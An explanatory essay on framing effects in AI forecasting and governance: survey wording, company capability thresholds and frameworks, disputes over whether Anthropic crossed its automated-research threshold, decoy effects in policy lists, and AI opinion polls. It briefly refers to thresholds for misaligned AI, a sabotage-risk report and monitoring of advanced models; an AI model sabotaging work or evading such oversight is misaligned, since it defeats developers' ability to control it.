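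The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions are close to identical, since a job consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind. Only the researchers who were asked about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, but this should have made little difference by itself.

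A second experiment within each question changed the form of the answer. Half the researchers received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years for each. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each.

| Question | Form of answer | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Both combined | 2047 |
| All tasks | Researchers supply the years | 2040 |
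| All tasks | Researchers supply the probabilities | 2057 |
| All occupations | Both combined | 2116 |

The forecast wait for machines that can do every task doubled, from 17 years to 34, when respondents gave probabilities for set periods instead of years for set probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same tendency. One possible reason is that a list ending at 50 years makes a long wait look normal. Another is that respondents who are reluctant to commit can give every listed period a low probability, but must name a date when asked for the year the probability reaches 50%. The survey didn't test either explanation.

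Forecasts can show a real trend even when framing makes the dates themselves unreliable. In 2022, the combined forecast for all tasks was 37 years away. A year later, even the question wording that produced later dates gave 34 years, so the shift towards earlier dates was probably real. A newspaper that compared one year's answer about occupations with the next year's answer about tasks would have found a much larger shift that never happened.

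The survey's dates for advanced AI are older than the publication date suggests, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey in October 2025, two years after the researchers gave their answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much less progress than there was. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

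More recent surveys disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that about half of the surveyed people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for its own definition of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The surveys differ in both respondents and definitions, so the twenty-year gap can't be attributed to either alone.

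Todd's results are a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat sooner than the slower surveys suggest. They are weaker evidence about the date itself, because a forecaster can correctly predict the next test results but misjudge how much they matter. Epoch AI makes the related point that someone may expect AI to do very well on tests soon and still think human-level AI is far off.

### One forecast in five forms

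The official's advisers could word their forecast of when AI will be able to do most office work in at least five ways. The dates 2028, 2033 and 2055 are the forecaster's own, and the other figures in the table come from the lognormal curve used earlier. The table assumes elections every five years, with the next in mid-2029. The last column is a judgement about how people would probably respond.

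| Form | Wording | What it invites the reader to do |
|---|---|---|
| A year | "AI will be able to do most office work by 2033." | Plan for 2033, and complain in 2034 if it hasn't happened |
| Median with interval | "It is as likely as not by 2033, with an 80% chance that it comes between 2028 and 2055." | Plan for 2033 and treat the interval as a technical detail |
| Three quantiles | "The chance is 25% by mid-2029, 50% by the start of 2033 and 75% by mid-2040." | Choose a date to suit the costs |
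| By term of office | "The chance is 25% before the next election, 32% in the following term, 16% in the one after, and 27% later." | Ask whose problem it is |
| Two-date sentence | "We can't rule it out before 2030, and it will probably happen before 2040." | Take early arrival seriously without expecting it |

A bare year is the worst of the five as a forecast. Ord thinks academics hope people will take it as a median, but that most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects "four years" to be heard as "between three and five". He offers no study to support this, but the newspapers' treatment of 2027 fits it. A single year is fine for announcing a decision. If the official decides to have her scheme ready by mid-2029, she can publish that date, as long as she calls it a planning date rather than a prediction.

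A median with an interval is compact and accurate, which suits a technical annex, but a hurried reader will probably remember only the median date, much as people focused on the line in the hurricane cone.

Three quantiles are more useful for a budget office, because its staff can choose the date that fits the cost of being late. They may need an additional quantile if that cost is high. For example, if each year of being late costs nine times as much as each year of being early, the best date is the 10th percentile, which the quartiles leave out. Three numbers may be too many for a general audience. In the discussion of Ord's argument, one participant proposed giving three, as American universities do when they publish applicants' test scores. Another replied that more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

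A minister plans around terms of office, so Ord's division by presidential term suits her. But the largest share of the probability, 32%, falls in the next term, so she may conclude that her successor can deal with it. Her advisers should therefore explain what could happen if she waits. If the scheme takes two years to build and the next government starts it in mid-2029, there is about a 41% chance that the AI will arrive before the scheme opens. The advisers should also calculate these percentages from the forecaster's dates, because asking the forecaster to assign probabilities to four categories could pull the answers towards 25% each.

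The two-date sentence follows a wording that Ord suggested for the public, in which leading forecasters can't rule out the AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. It is the best of the five for a newspaper because it is short, contains no jargon and gives readers no single year to remember. Its weakness is the phrase "can't rule out", which most people would use for a remote possibility, while the official's forecast puts the chance before 2030 at about 30%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's correction suggested using words of estimative probability, a system that ties words such as "probable" to agreed ranges of percentages. A newspaper has no room to explain this, so it would do better to print the numbers, such as "about a 30% chance before 2030, and about 74% before 2040".

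When a forecast changes, a news report has to give the old and new values of the same statistic for the same event, along with any conditions. In January 2026, an accurate sentence would have been, "Kokotajlo now thinks AI as good as top experts is as likely as not by the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than he thought last April." For November, it might be, "If nobody deliberately slows development, the group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028." Either sentence would fit in the first paragraph of a news story, though a year would make a better headline.

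## Setting and labelling capability tiers

The labour official could avoid publishing a date by tying her scheme to a capability tier, as AI companies do with their safety promises. Somebody still has to decide how many tiers there are, what to call them and how to tell which one AI has reached. A set of tiers also has a middle, as a set of scenarios does.

### How a tier works

To work, a capability tier needs a description of an ability, a test for it, and a duty that follows. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI tests its models for this before release. If a model reaches this level, the company must add security controls and safeguards against misuse before outsiders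 can use it.

### The levels in five systems

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how Anthropic's original 2023 policy paired successive levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic has since dropped most of its system of levels. In March 2025, it stopped promising to define the tests for each level one step ahead, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four separate thresholds. The company still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections on its existing models, but no longer uses them to set requirements for future ones.

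Under its original framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. It could release a model that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and keep developing one that rated high or below. From GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025, it gave successive major models an overall rating of medium, although their abilities differed a good deal.

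Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped distinguishing between the low and medium tiers in April 2025. It kept only High and Critical, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". Low and medium had led to the same decision, so OpenAI lost little by no longer separating them.

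The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, mostly one for each kind of danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, so simple software that decides who gets a place on a vocational course is high-risk, while even a very advanced spam filter is minimal-risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The OECD's capability indicators, which Hobbs and colleagues used to describe their scenarios, grade AI systems without attaching any duties to the grades.

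| System | Number of levels | Names | What happens at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four separate thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Planned protections, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Two in each of three areas | High, Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
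| Google DeepMind | Mostly one per danger | Critical Capability Levels | A safety review and stronger security |
| EU AI Act | Four | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | A ban; detailed legal duties; disclosure; no specific duties |
| OECD indicators | Five on each of nine scales | 1 to 5 | Nothing |

The same tier name can mean different things in different systems. "High" is the lower of OpenAI's two levels and the second-highest of the EU's four. Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met when AI progress doubles in speed. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Although the baselines differ, a company whose progress had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold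 and well short of OpenAI's.

### Why a ladder invites a middle rating

People tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In 1910, the psychologist Harry Hollingworth described a "central tendency of judgment", in which people who tried to reproduce sizes they had seen made the small ones too large and the large ones too small. This can be sensible, since someone with a hazy memory will usually be closer if she guesses near the average. Someone rating AI also has reason to avoid a 5 out of 5, which leaves no room to record further progress next year, and a 1, which will make her look complacent if something goes wrong.

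Numbered levels also look evenly spaced. Suppose each level on a five-level ladder is four times as dangerous as the one below. Level 3 is 16 times as dangerous as level 1, but only a sixteenth as dangerous as level 5. A reader who assumes even spacing will overestimate the danger of level 3 relative to level 5 and underestimate it relative to level 1.

Word labels cause a different problem, because "medium" sounds moderate however it is defined. Few people would guess that a medium rating for weapons on OpenAI's original scale meant that a model could meaningfully help experts develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

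The Government Office for Science placed each of the British scenarios on six scales from 1 to 5, including capability, security and labour displacement, but its table of scales describes only the ends. A capability score of 1 means that AI can automate many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones, and a 5 means that it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. An official scoring AI's likely abilities in 2030 would have to decide for herself what 2, 3 and 4 mean.

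The Government Office for Science explains that a score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A reader who sees only the chart could mistake a 3 for modest change when it means a large one. A 5 is also good on some scales, such as security, and bad on others, such as worker displacement, so an average across them would be meaningless.

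None of this is a serious flaw in scales meant for telling five stories apart, because the full text explains each score. In Slow Burn, for example, the text accompanying a 3 for global cooperation describes continuing strategic competition and growing use of trade controls. The flaw would become serious if a department used the same numbers to decide when to act.

It helps to describe every level in words, as the OECD does, but its ratings for late 2024 still gave AI a 2 or a 3 on all nine scales. Those ratings may well have been right, though the numbers alone can't show whether the raters were also avoiding the ends of the scales. A single overall level would be worse still, as Hobbs and colleagues' variants, such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, show. AI that is excellent at office work but very poor at physical work could get the same average as AI that is mediocre at both, and the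 official would need quite different schemes for them.

### Terror alerts, avalanches and risk matrices

An older tiered scale, the terror alert that the United States introduced in March 2002, used only two of its five levels nationally in nine years. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level started at yellow and never went below it. It rose to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for about three months in total, and returned to yellow each time. The government used red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain.

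The alert level most likely stayed elevated because of the incentives of the officials who set it. An official who lowered it to green just before an attack would face lasting blame, while keeping it at yellow through a quiet year carried little risk for her. Staff who rate AI models face a similar imbalance, though commercial pressure may push them towards lower ratings. The comparison is also limited because the colours weren't based on a published test, and the threat may really have been elevated throughout. The record covers only how officials chose the level, not how the public interpreted it.

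The European avalanche danger scale runs from 1 (low) through 2 (moderate), 3 (considerable) and 4 (high) to 5 (very high). Swiss forecasters have issued level 3 on roughly 30% of winter days, and about half of avalanche deaths have happened at that level. Level 2 accounts for about half the days and 30% of the deaths. On average, a level 3 day has therefore had nearly three times as many deaths as a level 2 day.

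Deaths would be concentrated at level 3 even if every skier understood the five-level scale perfectly, because level 3 is common, dangerous and compatible with a good day out, whereas level 4 is rare and keeps many people at home. Some skiers probably do see 3 out of 5 and think "average", but the figures can be explained without that misreading.

The avalanche scale is better evidence about the spacing between levels. In 2021, Kurt Winkler and colleagues used recorded ski tours to estimate that the risk to backcountry skiers in Switzerland rises about fourfold from one level to the next. AI tiers could be just as unevenly spaced, but nobody has the data to check. Avalanche forecasters issue a new forecast every day and soon learn whether the slopes slid, whereas a dangerous AI capability may appear only once.

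A *risk matrix* is a ladder built from two others. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank them backwards. Take a two-by-two grid that divides both scales at 50:

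| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity out of 100 | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (high) | 15 (low) | 9 | Medium |
| B | 40% (low) | 35 (low) | 14 | Low |

Hazard B does over 50% more harm than A but gets the lower rating. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more likely hazards tend to be less severe, as in this example. His result applies to any AI ladder that combines likelihood and severity into one label. It doesn't apply directly to the companies' thresholds, which describe what a model can do and leave its expected harm to a separate analysis.

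### Replacing a ladder with thresholds

Suppose the official's ministry rates AI's threat to office jobs as low, medium, high or critical. AI can now do week-long assignments alone, which suggests a high rating. Employers have cut junior hiring, which suggests medium, but have laid off almost no experienced staff, which suggests low. Her advisers settle on medium, which is defensible, but she can't tell from the rating what to do.

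She could replace the ladder with yes-or-no questions. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | It counts as "yes" when | What the ministry then does |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do a week's office work alone? | Independent graders accept at least half of 1,000 week-long assignments | Signs standby contracts with colleges |
| Is AI shutting out new entrants? | Junior office vacancies stay 25% below their level of two years earlier for two quarters, while other vacancies hold up | Admits school leavers who have never had an office job |
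| Are experienced staff losing their jobs? | Their share of unemployment claims stays above a set level for two quarters | Activates the contracts |
| Can AI do the jobs the scheme trains people for? | AI passes the same test on assignments from those jobs | Stops adding places and pays for income support instead |

On the evidence above, the answers are probably yes, yes, no and no. The ministry signs the contracts but doesn't activate them yet, and it admits school leavers. The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, which the old ladder reduced to four labels. The answers can also change to yes in any order. If AI becomes able to do the jobs in the training catalogue before many people have been laid off, the ministry can change the scheme before it has spent most of the money.

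A yes-or-no question has no middle option, but the temptation to pick the middle can return when the ministry sets the pass marks. If the minister's advisers propose 25%, 50% and 75%, then 50% will look like the reasonable compromise. They should choose the lowest score at which the contracts would be worth their cost.

### What a threshold loses

A capability threshold gives no warning until AI crosses it. Terrorism alerts in the United States had a similar problem. In 2011, the government replaced its colour-coded system with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", to be used only for credible threats. It had issued neither by December 2015, when it added a bulletin because the new system had no formal way to describe more general dangers.

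An earlier threshold can restore some of the warning. If the contracts take a year to negotiate and AI's score on the office test has been rising by ten points every six months, the ministry should start negotiating at 30% to be ready at 50%. If progress speeds up, even 30% will be too late. OpenAI uses its High threshold for self-improvement partly in this way, as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the security and safety research it would need at the Critical threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds to its policy.

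Adding an earlier threshold gives each question three possible answers: no, nearly and yes. This again creates a small set of tiers, with "nearly" in the middle. "Nearly" does less harm than "medium" as long as it carries its own duty, in this case to start negotiating.

Four separate answers are also harder to report and compare than a single rating. A minister or newspaper can simply say that the threat has risen from medium to high. Two countries that ask different questions can't easily compare their results. Publishing the score beside each answer would help, since readers could see that AI had gone from 20% to 45% on the office test even though the answer was still no.

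### Disputes over whether AI has crossed the line

A threshold makes small differences matter. Suppose AI's true success rate on the office assignments is 47%, just short of the pass mark. If graders checked only 100 assignments, it would pass by luck about 31% of the time. If they checked 1,000, that would fall to about 3%. But a larger sample can't settle what counts as a week's work, and most arguments over AI companies' thresholds have been about that kind of question.

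Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The company can conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a year at double the pace would make it about 81 times as effective, since the gains multiply.

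In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR examined the private version of the company's report and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A ladder of capability tiers would probably have given 1.97 and 2.03 the same label and avoided the argument.

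On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about a trend. Waiting for proof would have had a drawback, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

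However, outsiders can't check the decision. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic also revised the threshold itself. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it ruled out cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Both changes are reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a company that revises its own threshold as it gets close will struggle to convince sceptics that it didn't do so for its own convenience.

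One way to handle such doubts is to agree beforehand what to do when the answer is unclear. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish without subjective judgements. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

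The official could use the planning-date rule for the same purpose. If missing a crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ministry should act once there is a 10% chance that AI has crossed the line. Her advisers would still argue about the probability, but they wouldn't need to agree that AI had probably crossed it.

OpenAI had a different problem because it set a threshold before deciding which safeguards the threshold would require. Under version 2 of its framework, a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it had not yet done. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold sounded extremely high.

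Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's Astra model reached the Critical tier. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to that threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical and set out stronger safeguards. OpenAI did apply its own label, which counts in the system's favour, but it had left the most important duty to be worked out when the release of a finished product depended on it.

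Anthropic would reply that detailed lists of controls written years ahead turn out to be too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer must be able to argue about the safety of its systems and to leave the means open. That is a fair point about technical safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it applies less to the official, who already knows what a contract with a college looks like and can agree the price and number of places in advance. She should also decide who marks the test. If the finance ministry has to pay for the places, its staff shouldn't judge whether half of the assignments were good enough.

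## Writing a list of policy options

When AI crosses a threshold, a government has to respond, and somebody has to list the possible responses. Suppose the labour official joins a committee on the companies that build the most advanced AI, and its staff offer three policies. Under *audits*, independent experts check every new model and publish their findings. Under *licensing*, a company needs the government's permission to train a model above a certain size. Under a *halt*, nobody may train a model more powerful than today's until researchers show how to control it. Licensing is the middle option only because the staff listed it with audits and a halt.

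### Experiments on policies and legal cases

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on lists of policies than on lists of products. In *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997), the political scientist Kaisa Herne examined the compromise and attraction effects in choices between government programmes. The programmes were highly stylized, with numbers standing for their features, so participants faced much the same task as shoppers comparing calculators. Herne found in *The Effects of Decoy Gambles on Individual Choice* (1999) that such effects persisted when people chose between gambles for real money.

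In six American survey experiments published in 2017, respondents compared a moderate liberal policy with a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme policy on one side. Adding the extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and more people preferred that moderate policy to the one on the other side.

The respondents' own positions on the issues didn't move, but support for a policy can change anyway. For example, a voter might place herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (no rules for AI) to 10 (no AI development), with audits at 3 and licensing at 7.5. Audits are closer to her view. If she then hears about a halt to AI development, licensing may seem more like 6.5, which is closer to her than audits are. She now prefers licensing, even though her own position is still 5.

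These experiments measured only people's relative preference between the two moderate policies, so they don't show whether either policy gained votes overall. The size of the effect also differed between samples, perhaps because participants in some samples were more liberal or paid more attention. And there is no reason to expect an effect among people with extreme views, who may be the most involved in a fight over AI regulation.

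*Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports both effects in law, across five experiments. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) describes one of them. Stanford undergraduates advised an economist who believed that a university had refused her tenure because she was a woman. She wanted compensation, a public admission of wrongdoing and progress for women in economics. The university's first offer was an affirmative action plan, with no admission and no money. The second was a public admission and $45,000. Of the students who saw only these two offers, 50% recommended the second. Of those who also saw a third offer, a public admission and $35,000 for her favourite charity, 76% recommended the second.

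The third offer should have made no difference, since the client could take the $45,000, give $35,000 to charity and keep the rest. This is the attraction effect, with the third offer working as the ugly pen did. The committee's staff could try to produce the same effect by adding a second version of licensing with the same checks and twice the waiting time.

Professional training doesn't necessarily stop a proposal from influencing people who have just rejected it. In another experiment that Bordalo and colleagues describe, federal magistrate judges read about an electrician who could no longer walk after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, and only two granted it. The judges who had considered the motion awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million among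 those who hadn't. They were anchoring on a number rather than choosing from a list, but the result is a reason to doubt that officials can dismiss an absurd option without being influenced by it.

### Moving the middle

Anyone who writes the list can decide which policy is in the middle by adding a weaker or a stronger one.

| Policies already on the list | Policy added | New middle | Who might add it |
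|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, licensing | Voluntary promises | Audits | A company that could live with audits but not with licensing |
| Audits, licensing | A halt | Licensing | A regulator who wants the power to refuse permission |
| Licensing, a halt | A permanent ban | A halt | A campaigner who wants development to stop for now |

The method works equally well for all three. In each case, the advocate adds a policy that goes further in the same direction than the one she wants. Commentators call the range of policies that the public finds acceptable the *Overton window*, and some activists recommend arguing for extreme positions to shift it. Even someone who proposes a permanent ban because she believes in it, not as a trick, may make a halt look moderate.

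In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger, who was Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that officials would give the decision-maker only one real option and put it in the middle so that it was easy to find. He joked that the classic list would consist of nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

The official can test for this by crossing out every policy that nobody on the committee would vote for. If only one is left, the staff have made a recommendation and should defend it as one. The test fails when the outer options are weak but somebody might still vote for them. The result also depends on who is on the committee, since a halt may have no supporters among officials but many among voters.

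### Middle answers in opinion polls

Politicians often learn what voters want from polls, which also present lists of options. Pollsters have known for decades that more people give a middle answer when the list includes one. In experiments by Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman (1980), offering a middle answer raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. In another series of experiments from the same year, the increase was 15 to 49 points.

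The interpretation of a poll with a middle answer depends on which side the people who choose it would otherwise have taken. In Presser and Schuman's experiments, the middle answer drew supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers, so the balance between them stayed the same. The balance changed in two of the three comparable experiments in the other series, so a pollster can't assume that adding a middle answer will preserve it.

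A middle answer can also mean "I don't know", as a 3 on a five-point scale can. *Middle alternatives revisited* examines this use and notes that a middle answer may attract people who lean one way but don't want the effort of working out which. This could matter in polls on the speed of AI development. A September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

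Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes a fourth answer, "not sure". In the February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. The polls were seven months apart and worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the 27% who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right had no firm opinion. A minister who counted them all as satisfied would probably overestimate support for the present pace.

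The wording of the middle answer matters too. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June, 37% chose the last answer. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI regulation, asked a similar question with "totally neutral" in the middle, and 19% chose it. Someone who is very excited and very worried can say she feels both equally, but she isn't neutral. The two organizations also recruited people differently, which may account for part of the gap.

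Pew rotates the first two answer options and always puts "equally" last. In experiments from the 1980s, the political scientist George Bishop found that people chose a middle option more often when it came at the end of the list. This effect could make the 37% somewhat too high, but it wouldn't explain a change over time, because Pew has kept the options the same.

### What survives a change of wording

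Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that asked different questions about AI. He left out polls from online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. All five surveys found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% good, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The negative shares are nearly equal, but the positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, where only 11% gave neither answer. Perhaps many people who say they are equally concerned and excited expect AI to do more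 good than harm, though this is only a guess because the questions differ in other ways. A journalist who cites the six-to-one ratio should also mention the 37% in between.

People who gave the middle answer might change the result if they had to pick a side. The last column of the table shows what share of them would have to pick the smaller side to produce a tie. The third row comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey, which asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether AI's impact was positive or negative.

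| Survey | Larger side | Middle | Smaller side | Share of the middle needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, pace of development | 64% too fast | 27% | 8% too slow | Even all of them wouldn't be enough |
| Pew, feelings about AI | 52% concerned | 37% | 9% excited | Even all of them wouldn't be enough |
| Annenberg, impact of AI | 42% negative | 32% | 17% positive | 89% |

In the first two surveys, enthusiastic people would not be a majority even if everyone who chose the middle answer leaned their way. In the third, they would be a majority only if nearly nine in ten of those who chose the middle answer did. The evidence that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI is therefore strong, but it is harder to tell how much more worried they are.

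Some people hold a middle view, so leaving out the middle answer isn't the solution. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) recommends including it in rating scales. A pollster can then ask the people who chose it whether they lean one way. Wang and Krosnick found that this follow-up improved the data, though the improvement was only marginally significant.

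### From worry to policy

A government can't infer from voters' worry about AI whether they want audits, licensing or a halt. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults about this in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

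The 64% combines two answers with different consequences. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% chose the most restrictive answer, that superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe. The pollsters classed a further 16% as "ambiguous", between those who objected to development under present conditions and those who accepted it. So respondents did not cluster in the middle here.

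Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". According to the description, many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Such a description may be necessary because few people have a settled view of superhuman AI, but a different description could have produced different answers.

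People in the survey also rated several approaches one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until AI was proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% must have supported both. They might want a pause first and regulated development afterwards, or like anything that sounds cautious. A government can learn from ratings like these which policies people would accept, but not which they would choose.

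AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that made 1,007 likely voters choose between paired policies on the most advanced AI. One option was a ban on models more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, much like the committee's halt.

| Pair of policies | First | Second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
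| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Mandatory standards are the middle policy of the three, but respondents saw only two policies at a time, so the standards can't have won by being the middle option. The wording may have helped, since the standards came with specific safeguards against biological weapons and loss of control. The respondents also came from the kind of opt-in panel that Roser excluded. Even so, these paired choices are much better evidence that people want standards than a majority for the middle of three options would be.

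They also allow an estimate of how voters would choose from a list of all three. If voters see the policies as a line from no regulation to a ban, the 21% who prefer a ban to standards should rank the ban first, and the 8% who prefer no regulation to standards should rank no regulation first. About 14% are unsure, which leaves about 57% for standards. If a poll listing all three policies found 70% for standards, the extra 13 points would suggest a compromise effect.

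The last row shows that the two extremes are far from equally unpopular, since a ban beat its opposite by 63% to 17%. An adviser who listed no regulation and a ban as matching extremes would be treating a popular policy as unthinkable. Officials may have good reasons to reject a ban, but they can't assume that voters find it absurd.

Support for a policy also depends on the alternative presented with it. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safeguards, support for the same ban fell to 38%. This shift is reasonable, because people were answering a different question. But a campaigner who reports that "57% want to ban data centres" leaves out the alternative respondents were given.

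By contrast, one question in the survey offered three positions together. Half of the voters would let American states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating it. The first is the middle position, and it may well be what people want. But because the survey didn't also offer these positions in pairs, nobody can tell how much of the 50% is due to the presence of the other two.

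Agree-or-disagree questions have a different weakness, which is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Schuman and Presser found that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but when they reversed the statement, only 43.2% disagreed. When the AI Policy Institute used this format, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch. Subtracting Schuman and Presser's 16-point difference would still leave 70%, so the majority is probably real. But the 86% shouldn't be compared directly with the 66% who chose standards over a ban.

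### Rules for the committee's list

The committee can borrow the pollsters' methods. Members should first judge each policy against what would happen without it, before they see the others. They can then compare the policies in pairs, and look at the full list last. If a member rates audits above licensing in a pair but prefers licensing once a halt is on the list, the committee should ask her why. She may have learned something from considering the halt, or licensing may just look safer beside it. Three policies make only three pairs, but ten make 45, so the committee will need to cut a long list before members compare pairs.

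People who judge each policy on its own find it hard to say whether a licensing system that takes four months to approve a model is slow, because they have nothing to compare it with. The staff can supply a comparison from outside the list, such as how long regulators take to approve a new medicine.

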